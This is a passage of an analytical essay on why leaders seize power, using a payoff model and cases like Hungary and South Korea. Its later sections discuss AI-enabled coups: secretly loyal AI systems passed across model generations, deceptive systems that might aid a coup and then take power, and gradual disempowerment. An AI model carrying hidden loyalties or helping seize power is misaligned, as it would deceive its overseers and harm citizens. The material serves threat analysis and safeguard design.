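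This model also has no seizure of power, because its executive always obeys the court, which Bukele did not do during the pandemic. Evidence on restraint by courts and other elites is thin. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, 27 study restraint by citizens.

### Adding a seizure that can fail

Miller's 2021 model, also covered in Grillo and colleagues' survey, comes closer to addressing the decision to strike. In it, an incumbent can secretly try to subvert democracy to stay in power. Citizens have to rely on the opposition to warn them, but the opposition has a reason to raise false alarms because it takes office if citizens overthrow the incumbent.

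Democracy is stable in Miller's model only when both sides have a reasonable chance of winning elections. An incumbent who is unlikely to win has no way to stay in office except by undermining democracy. If the incumbent is very likely to win, the opposition has little hope of winning and calls for protests too often, so the incumbent gains less from restraint. Democracy can also become less stable when citizens are more willing to mobilize, because the opposition then has more reason to raise false alarms.

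The following illustration is simpler and uses invented numbers. Keeping power is worth 100 to the leader, losing an election is worth 0, and a failed seizure is worth −100 because it may lead to prison or exile. Let *p* be the chance that a seizure succeeds and *q* the chance of winning the election. A seizure is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, or 200*p* − 100. The election is worth 100*q*. The leader strikes when:

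200*p* − 100 > 100*q*

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Value of a seizure | Value of the election | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in office | 0.2 | 0.5 | −60 | 50 | Hold the election |
| Early, after losing support | 0.2 | 0.3 | −60 | 30 | Hold the election |
| After erosion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80 | 90 | Hold the election |
| After erosion, then losing support | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80 | 30 | Strike |

Early in office, the leader gains more from erosion than from a seizure. Erosion that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the value of the election from 50 to 90. The same measures raise *p*, because they remove judges and officials who might block a seizure. A leader who erodes democracy only to win elections therefore also becomes better able to seize power, even without having planned to.

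Erosion therefore makes a rupture both easier and less necessary. After erosion, the leader only slightly prefers the election, by 90 to 80, and would prefer a seizure if *q* fell below 0.8. Early in office, the leader would choose the election even with no chance of winning, because a loss is worth 0 and a seizure −60. If the illustration captures the main incentives, ruptures should cluster where an entrenched leader faces defeat.

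In the model of Howell and colleagues, by contrast, the prospect of defeat restrains an executive, because authority in their model cannot help anyone stay in office. An executive who expects to hand over authority has reason to limit it, but would have reason to expand it if it could be used to stay in office.

### Does threatened defeat explain known cases?

Term limits are a useful test because they leave even a popular leader no lawful chance of staying. In Little and Meng's count, only leaders in authoritarian or hybrid regimes tried to stay past their limits. This fits the table, in which the same shock changes a leader's choice only where checks are already weak. But not every attempt was a rupture, because some leaders evaded the limits through friendly courts or referendums.

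Evidence from authoritarian elections is consistent with this. Democratic Audit's *When authoritarian leaders start feeling insecure, nobody wins* (2016) reports that backsliding is 58 percent more likely after elections in which the opposition improves on its previous result. The figure measures further tilting of the rules, not seizures of power, and does not cover leaders of democracies.

The blocked recall vote in Venezuela fits the prediction well, and so does Jammeh's failed attempt to stay in office after losing Gambia's election.

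Hungary is the clearest case against the prediction, because Orbán lost after sixteen years in office and conceded. Perhaps he controlled the courts but could not have relied on soldiers and police, so *p* was never near 0.9. However, anyone who estimates *p* only after seeing whether a leader struck can make the prediction fit every case. Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) also left office after eroding democratic checks, as *Democratic hypocrisy in practice* describes, although it was less entrenched than Orbán's party.

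Leaders have also struck without being entrenched or facing an imminent election. Fujimori in 1992 and Saied in 2021 had done little to erode checks beforehand, but both had the army's support, so *p* was probably high from the start. Anything that made a leader less dependent on willing soldiers, as advanced AI might, could also raise *p*. Fujimori and Saied also faced legislatures they did not control. The illustration values keeping office at 100 whether or not the leader can govern freely, so it leaves out the freedom to govern that they hoped to gain.

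Whether Bukele was threatened with defeat depends on what counts as defeat. He was popular enough in 2021 to win almost any election, but the constitution barred him from running in 2024. If the term limit was his concern, his lawful chance of staying in office was zero. If he mainly wanted to remove judges who obstructed him, the prospect of defeat mattered little. In the illustration, a popular leader may also strike when success is nearly certain, which with *q* at 0.9 means once *p* exceeds 0.95.

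Yoon in South Korea and Bolsonaro in Brazil were in political trouble but had only partly eroded the checks on their power. Across these cases, as in Pion-Berlin and colleagues' comparison, political trouble preceded attempts to seize power more consistently than entrenchment did, though many leaders in trouble never make such an attempt.

### Striking before or after the vote

The illustration treats the choice as final, but a leader who loses an election can still try to seize power afterwards. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, and the leader strikes only after losing the election. If defeat leaves *p* unchanged, waiting is worth 30 + 0.7 × 80, or 86. Striking immediately is worth 80, so the leader waits. If defeat would reduce *p* to 0.6, waiting is worth 30 + 0.7 × 20, or 44, so the leader strikes before the vote.

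Defeat can reduce *p* because people learn from it. In the model from *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013), citizens and the incumbent observe the election result, which may include fraud. The incumbent then decides whether to leave, and citizens can protest if the incumbent stays. The incumbent may step down after a bad enough result even though nobody can enforce the rules. Peaceful turnover at the legal threshold is more likely when elections are very informative and citizens are not too polarized.

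This may help explain Orbán's concession. Once a leader has lost, a seizure is worth attempting only if *p* is above 0.5, and a heavy defeat on record turnout could have pushed *p* below that. It may also explain why some governments block votes before they are held, as Maduro's did in 2016 but not in 2024.

The leader may also misjudge *p*, since commanders who privately oppose a seizure have reason to hide it. Bolsonaro reportedly sounded out his commanders before acting, while Yoon learned how his troops would respond only after he deployed them.

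### Repeated elections and rivals within the regime

Losing is rarely worth exactly 0. A defeated leader may return at a later election, which makes accepting defeat more attractive. If that prospect raises the value of losing to 40, the entrenched leader in the illustration strikes only when *q* falls below about 0.67, instead of 0.8. If losing means prison, making it as bad as a failed seizure, the leader strikes whenever *p* exceeds *q*. Even a weak leader with *p* at 0.2 would then strike if *q* were 0.1. Such a weak leader's position may be closer to that of Serrano and Castillo, who faced removal from office and had little support for a seizure.

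Repeated elections can also encourage restraint between parties. In a model by Helmke, Kroeger and Paine that Grillo and colleagues summarize, two parties alternate in office, and each refrains from tilting the rules as long as the other also refrains. This restraint holds only if neither party can tilt the rules very far and both can do so to a similar extent. If an incumbent gains a large advantage, the opponent is less able to retaliate, and both have less reason to hold back.

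Rivals within the regime can affect both *p* and the value of holding elections. In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Trebbi 2015), elections emerge as a way for ruling elites to share power, even without a threat of popular rebellion or any means of making binding promises. Insiders who benefit from that arrangement may oppose a leader who wants to end it. They may also abandon a leader whose defeat looks likely, so a fall in *q* could also reduce *p*. If *q* fell to 0.3 and *p* to 0.6, a seizure would be worth 20 and the election 30, so the entrenched leader would hold the election and risk losing.

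## Scenarios of AI-assisted power grabs

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI to replace human supporters or outmatch opponents. None is on record, and everything written about them so far is reasoning from scenarios. A scenario can show whether a chain of events is coherent and which assumptions it depends on, but not how likely it is. Vivid detail can mislead because it makes a scenario seem more plausible, while each added step that must go right for the plotter makes it less likely.

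The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts from the point that even dictators need other people, as the failed self-coup in Seoul also illustrates. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and workers have to keep the economy running. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could rule without these people's cooperation.

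"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, considers AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. It described these capabilities as far beyond those of existing systems, but noted that many researchers thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. By late 2026, AI systems have become good enough at hacking that developers keep some of these abilities from the general public, but no army has robots that can replace its soldiers. Ways of seizing power that need only software are therefore much closer to being feasible than those that need a robot army.

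### Loyal systems and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is *singular loyalty*, in which an AI workforce openly puts one leader's orders first. There would be pressure to make government systems follow the law instead, but a head of state often has a formal claim to obedience as commander in chief, and a crisis could rush the decision. In one scenario, officials buy military robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Leaders may also want obedient systems for everyday reasons, long before they think of seizing power.

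An AI system has a *secret loyalty* when it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely beneficiary, because that person could have each generation of systems build the loyalty into the next until some of them were in use in the government or the army. In 2025, researchers could train models to deceive users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Deception and detection will both improve, so it is unclear whether hiding a loyalty will remain harder than finding one.

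*Exclusive access* means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this internal use, adds that a company could gain power over an elected government without intending to, if the government came to depend on the company's systems for critical operations.

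Existing coup data would miss some AI-assisted power grabs. Powell and Thyne count only coups plotted from inside the state, so they would exclude a takeover by a company head who used secretly loyal software to seize a government. If an elected leader used the same tools, the takeover would count as a self-coup or executive aggrandizement, depending on how quick and how legal the steps were.

### How AI could speed up the erosion of checks

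Much of Forethought's analysis concerns military AI, but it also describes four ways AI could help an elected leader weaken checks on their power without using robots.

Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because enforcement takes staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could inspect or prosecute far more people, starting with its opponents. In a modest real example, US officials said in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. The department could already revoke visas, but AI made it practical to read that many accounts.

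AI could also replace officials who might delay, leak or refuse an order. Forethought is most concerned about this happening in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In Venezuela, the governing side needed years of appointments to get an electoral council that would suspend a recall vote. If AI ran such a council, a leader might only have to change the AI's instructions.

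The third route is legal strategy, in which a leader could have AI search the constitution and statutes for loopholes. Fidesz saw without AI that a two-thirds vote could repeal Hungary's four-fifths rule, so AI would mainly help leaders find more loopholes. In July 2025, press reports described a US government AI tool for picking out federal regulations to repeal, with a goal of eliminating about half of them. Deregulation is not an attack on democratic checks, but it similarly requires reading a whole body of law for what the executive can undo.

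*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) formally models how an autocrat who inherits a government's AI systems can cause democratic failure, either through overt abuse that enforcers fail to stop or through plausibly defensible actions that still weaken constraints. It treats the second route partly as a search for such actions. In the model, written procedures help overseers audit decisions but also standardize the process for insiders.

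An executive that can search through more measures is more likely to find a legal way to weaken a check on its power. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty plausible-looking measures would both survive legal review and weaken a check. A staff that can work up ten such measures has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that succeeds, while an AI workforce that can work up a hundred has a 99 percent chance. If courts and opponents use their own AI to close half the loopholes, the AI workforce's chance falls only to 92 percent. They would have to close about nine in ten to bring it down to 40 percent.

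The last route is control of information. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters seize radio stations to convince each unit that the others have already joined. A leader who controlled the AI system that most officers consulted could create the same impression more efficiently. In slower backsliding, persuasion and targeted disinformation could help the leader win elections outright.

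Forethought adds that job losses and new political conflicts over AI could cause the kind of turmoil that researchers link to coups and backsliding. It also argues that a government able to tax a few AI companies has less need to keep its citizens prosperous.

The American examples show that governments are adopting AI for related work, but they are not evidence that any government has AI systems that put loyalty to a leader above the law.

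### Where the rupture falls

Forethought illustrates these routes with a scenario of an executive coup. A head of state cites national security to place all frontier AI development under a new agency, and gains sole access to its most capable systems. His party uses these systems to win landslide victories. He monitors the population, takes selected opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Finally, he replaces the legislature with a body of his own, without meaningful opposition.

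The scenario still contains a decisive rupture in the dissolution, a single dateable act that would be a legal break under most constitutions. But it hardly tests obedience, because by then nobody can refuse. The emergency declaration might be a better candidate for the decisive moment if courts and legislators could still have resisted it. An even earlier candidate is the moment when the leader obtained exclusive access, which would look like an administrative reorganization. The decisive moment was similarly hard to identify in Venezuela, where the suspension of the recall referendum in 2016 decided more than the open break of 2017.

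The scenario doesn't explain why a leader who wins landslides would dissolve the legislature. He might want freedom from legislators' objections, or fear that his popularity won't last. Without some such motive, dissolving the legislature would add little to his power.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson puts less emphasis on a final act. He says that an executive coup is usually less discrete than a military one, and that observers may only conclude near the end that the old order is gone. He uses "executive coup" and "self-coup" more loosely than Bermeo does, and his description is closer to an incumbent takeover.

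AI could also make the choice to obey or refuse come earlier. In Seoul, soldiers faced that choice when they reached the National Assembly. With automated forces, engineers and procurement officials might face it months or years before a power grab, when they decide whose orders the systems will follow. They could refuse, but they might not realize what they were deciding, and no crowd would gather outside to help them.

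### Losing influence without a power grab

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if nobody tried to seize power. Citizens influence the state explicitly, by voting, and implicitly, because the state needs their taxes, their labour and their willingness to serve as soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials also use discretion, and sometimes refuse orders.

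As AI takes over government work, the implicit influence people had by doing that work disappears. This can happen without any leader planning it, because governments that automate gain an advantage over rivals that don't, and AI systems are cheaper than staff. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards also survive, but the decisions they review have become so complex that the boards need more AI to understand them. Eventually even the politicians have little control.

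The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe differs from executive aggrandizement because no executive gains from it. The outcome serves institutional incentives that may not match what any group of people wants. Peru under its Congress is a partial precedent for democratic erosion without a dominant ruler, but Peru's legislators did gain.

Hadshar's view falls between this one and the coup scenarios. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives advice on careers addressing global problems, she describes a United States where party insiders use biased AI from large technology companies to choose candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, since few people have jobs, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Asked whether democracy has to collapse in the worst cases, she says it does "in spirit", though "not necessarily in form".

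Hadshar thinks such gradual dynamics could be just as dangerous as deliberate power grabs, according to a summary by her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi. Hadshar says that she and Davidson differ mainly in emphasis, because he also takes economic power and public confusion seriously. She expects the dangers to combine, with people losing their economic leverage and their understanding of events before someone takes advantage of this.

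The best historical evidence for the gradual view is the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to be less accountable to citizens. Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's democracy may have survived because it was strong before the oil arrived or because its dependence stayed moderate, and this comparison can't establish which. If nearly all revenue came from AI, a government's dependence would be much greater than Norway's, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether even a strong democracy would survive.

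A gradual loss of influence would be difficult to measure. V-Dem's electoral index covers whether elected officials actually govern, so its experts could in principle record the change, but they would have to notice it without an ouster or a closed parliament to draw their attention.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the problem and neglect opposition and conflict. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, so serious conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrives.

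Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this and reply that resistance in one area runs into pressure from another. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, while companies use their growing wealth to influence the state. The history of backsliding gives each side some support. Bermeo found that slow slides rarely provoke effective resistance, but Hungarian voters did eventually remove Orbán. They could do so because the election still determined who governed, which would no longer be true in the gradual scenario. Jedlička's point about early conflict is harder to answer, but such conflict might not protect democracy, since Forethought thinks turmoil would help a coup.

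### What AI does to the decision to strike

The formal illustration of a leader's choice gives one way to compare these views. With the same payoffs as before, the leader tries to seize power when *p*, the chance of success, exceeds 0.5 + *q*/2, where *q* is the chance of winning the election.

Take a half-eroded democracy in which *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.75. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Value of a seizure | Value of the election | Choice |
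|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 0.6 | 0.75 | 20 | 75 | Hold the election |
| AI makes a seizure more likely to succeed | 0.95 | 0.75 | 90 | 75 | Strike |
| AI helps the leader win votes | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 95 | Hold the election |
| AI does both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90 | 95 | Hold the election |
| AI does both, then the leader loses some support | 0.95 | 0.85 | 90 | 85 | Strike |
| AI helps only the opposition's campaign | 0.6 | 0.15 | 20 | 15 | Strike |

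Loyal security forces would mainly raise *p*, and a strike would be worthwhile once *p* passed 0.875. Better persuasion and legal manipulation would mainly raise *q*, making a strike unnecessary. The result could look like a healthy democracy with a very successful governing party. If AI raises both *p* and *q*, the leader still holds elections, but a ten-point fall in the chance of winning is enough to make a strike the better option.

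The last row is less intuitive. Giving the opposition better campaign tools could provoke a seizure if nothing were done to reduce the attempt's chance of success. Help for courts and for soldiers who want to refuse illegal orders would instead lower *p*.

AI could also change the leader's choice without changing the average *p* of 0.6. Suppose the leader thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.25. Without more information, a seizure is worth 20, and the leader holds the election. If such leaders could learn the true figure beforehand, half would find that a seizure was worth 90 and go ahead. Forethought suggests that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

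AI might also raise the value of success. Forethought expects loyal AI to give a new ruler an unusually stable grip on power, since the ruler would have no allies or officers to turn against them. If that raised the value of a successful seizure from 100 to 200, the attempt would be worth 80 even with *p* at 0.6, slightly more than the election's 75. This calculation simplifies the choice, because a leader who wins the election may be able to use the same AI to seize power later.

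Nobody has measured how AI affects either *p* or *q* in a real country, and many tools would affect both. Surveillance, for instance, can help a government target voters and find officers who might mutiny. Opponents will have some AI as well. AI might even weaken rulers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the long run it will make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous systems will act in ways that rulers can't control and because automation will leave many citizens jobless and resentful. The first reason depends on governments failing to make AI obedient. Forethought accepts that this could happen but points out that a plotter might not know that the AI was disobedient. Deceptive systems could help with a coup and then take power themselves.

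The order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter more than how powerful they eventually become. Software for persuasion and legal analysis is already available in some form, while robot soldiers are not. If that order holds, AI may first help leaders win elections and weaken checks on their power by legal means, and only later make a coup attractive. Advanced hacking could make a coup attractive sooner by giving a small group control over military forces it doesn't command.

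Hungary shows how winning an election and staying in power after losing one require different things. In the AXRP interview, Davidson called Hungary perhaps the best recent example of backsliding. To win in April 2026, Orbán would have had to move more than 7% of voters from Tisza to Fidesz. To stay in office after losing, he would have needed police and soldiers to enforce his refusal to leave. A very persuasive AI system might have moved enough voters, but it could not have kept him in office after a loss without some influence over the security forces.

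### Slow adoption, rival AI and reluctant officials

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In their view, AI can improve quickly while its effects on society take decades. Qureshi raised a military version of this objection with Hadshar, noting that procurement is slow, established suppliers resist competition and officers distrust systems they don't understand.

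Hadshar replied that armies can move fast under threat, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in four or five years. She worries more about long delays followed by a sudden rush, because an army that has barely used AI won't have learned how to vet it. The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison because it produced a new weapon without requiring the army to replace its soldiers or change its chain of command.

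Her other reply, that a plotter would not need a fully automated army, is stronger. Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions while everyone else stood aside. Slow adoption also offers less protection against software that helps lawyers, tax inspectors and campaign staff, because governments can buy it quickly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. Signing a contract is far from using AI in battle, but a department known for slow procurement had taken on four leading suppliers at once.

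A different objection is that courts, journalists and opposition parties will use AI too. Forethought largely agrees, and says that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, but it worries that capabilities will be unequal. Developers restrict dangerous abilities for good reasons, and senior executives or officials may be exempt from the restrictions. Even if both sides have access to the same model, one side will have more power if it can afford to run a thousand times as many copies. The examples of loophole-hunting above also suggest that defenders may need to be much more capable than the attacker.

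Bureaucratic resistance is perhaps the most serious obstacle to these scenarios. Officials can delay an AI project as easily as any other policy, and a leader who wants to replace them with AI needs many of them to describe their work, hand over data and test the new systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to prioritize his directives. Officials resign in protest, but he continues, and judges allow it under pressure.

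When a government depends on human staff, mass resignations leave it short of people who know how to run it. If AI can do the work, resignations speed up the replacement of officials. The outcome would then depend on when officials resisted, because they would have considerable power during the transition but little after it. A leader who understood this might automate the least controversial offices first.

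### Safeguards when every step is legal

Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. How much this safeguard helps depends on the leader's methods. In South Korea, a law-following system should have refused to enforce the ban on the National Assembly's activities. In El Salvador, it would have had to choose between the dismissed judges and the legislature that had just replaced them. In Hungary, it would have had almost no grounds to refuse.

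Forethought considers several ways for AI systems to settle ambiguous cases. They could defer to a committee, but then the committee could stage a coup. They could use their own judgment of what the law reasonably means, but someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought recommends testing systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before deployment.

AI systems' refusal to take part may also not be enough to stop a power grab. On AXRP, Davidson says that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine-tenths did nothing in response to a constitutional crisis. A system that did nothing whenever the law was unclear would help whoever acted first.

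Some proposed rules would apply whether or not an order is legal. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home. It also suggests dividing control, either by requiring several people to approve an order to a large group of weapons or by letting commanders direct many machines only through human subordinates. These rules would preserve something like the chance soldiers in Seoul had to stall, but they wouldn't stop a government from packing the courts.

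Audits for secret loyalties would address a different route to a power grab. To find a hidden objective, auditors need access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Even a perfect audit would not help against a president who openly demanded loyal systems. Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that such measures are helpful but narrow, and could shift the risk from one actor to another. For example, an audit that removed a company head's hidden control might leave a head of state with more reliable tools.

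Buying from several suppliers also guards against secret loyalties, since no single company could then control all of a government's systems. This works only if the suppliers are independent of each other. If they all used one company's AI to design their products, that company could compromise all of those products.

Competition among AI suppliers can make it harder for any one company to restrain a government. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. The company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Forethought had hoped that contract terms would be hard for a government to remove on its own, but the dispute suggests that a government with other suppliers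 can sometimes replace the company instead. Allowing all "lawful" uses is also a weak limit, because a leader with a compliant legislature can change the law.

Shared access to AI works better when each step is legal, because it is meant to help other people see and oppose what the leader is doing. Forethought wants legislators from all major parties, courts, auditors and, where safe, the public to have AI as capable as the executive's. Legislators could use it to work out what a hundred-page bill would do to the electoral commission before voting on it. But such analysis helps only people who still have some power. It would not have given El Salvador's opposition enough votes to protect the judges.

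Transparency about who uses which systems, and with how much computing power, is useful for similar reasons. In her *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar considers it a good candidate for a measure against both power grabs and gradual disempowerment. She also regards it as an open question whether it is better to prevent a power grab near the end, when people can recognize it, or earlier, when it looks like the ordinary erosion of checks on power.

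Waiting is risky because a leader can repeal safeguards in the meantime. Forethought admits this, but expects some safeguards to survive because other powerful groups benefit from them, and because many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose. Whether safeguards survive would depend largely on who could change the rules. A rule dividing control of military AI would be as fragile as Hungary's four-fifths requirement if the governing party could repeal it without other parties' votes.
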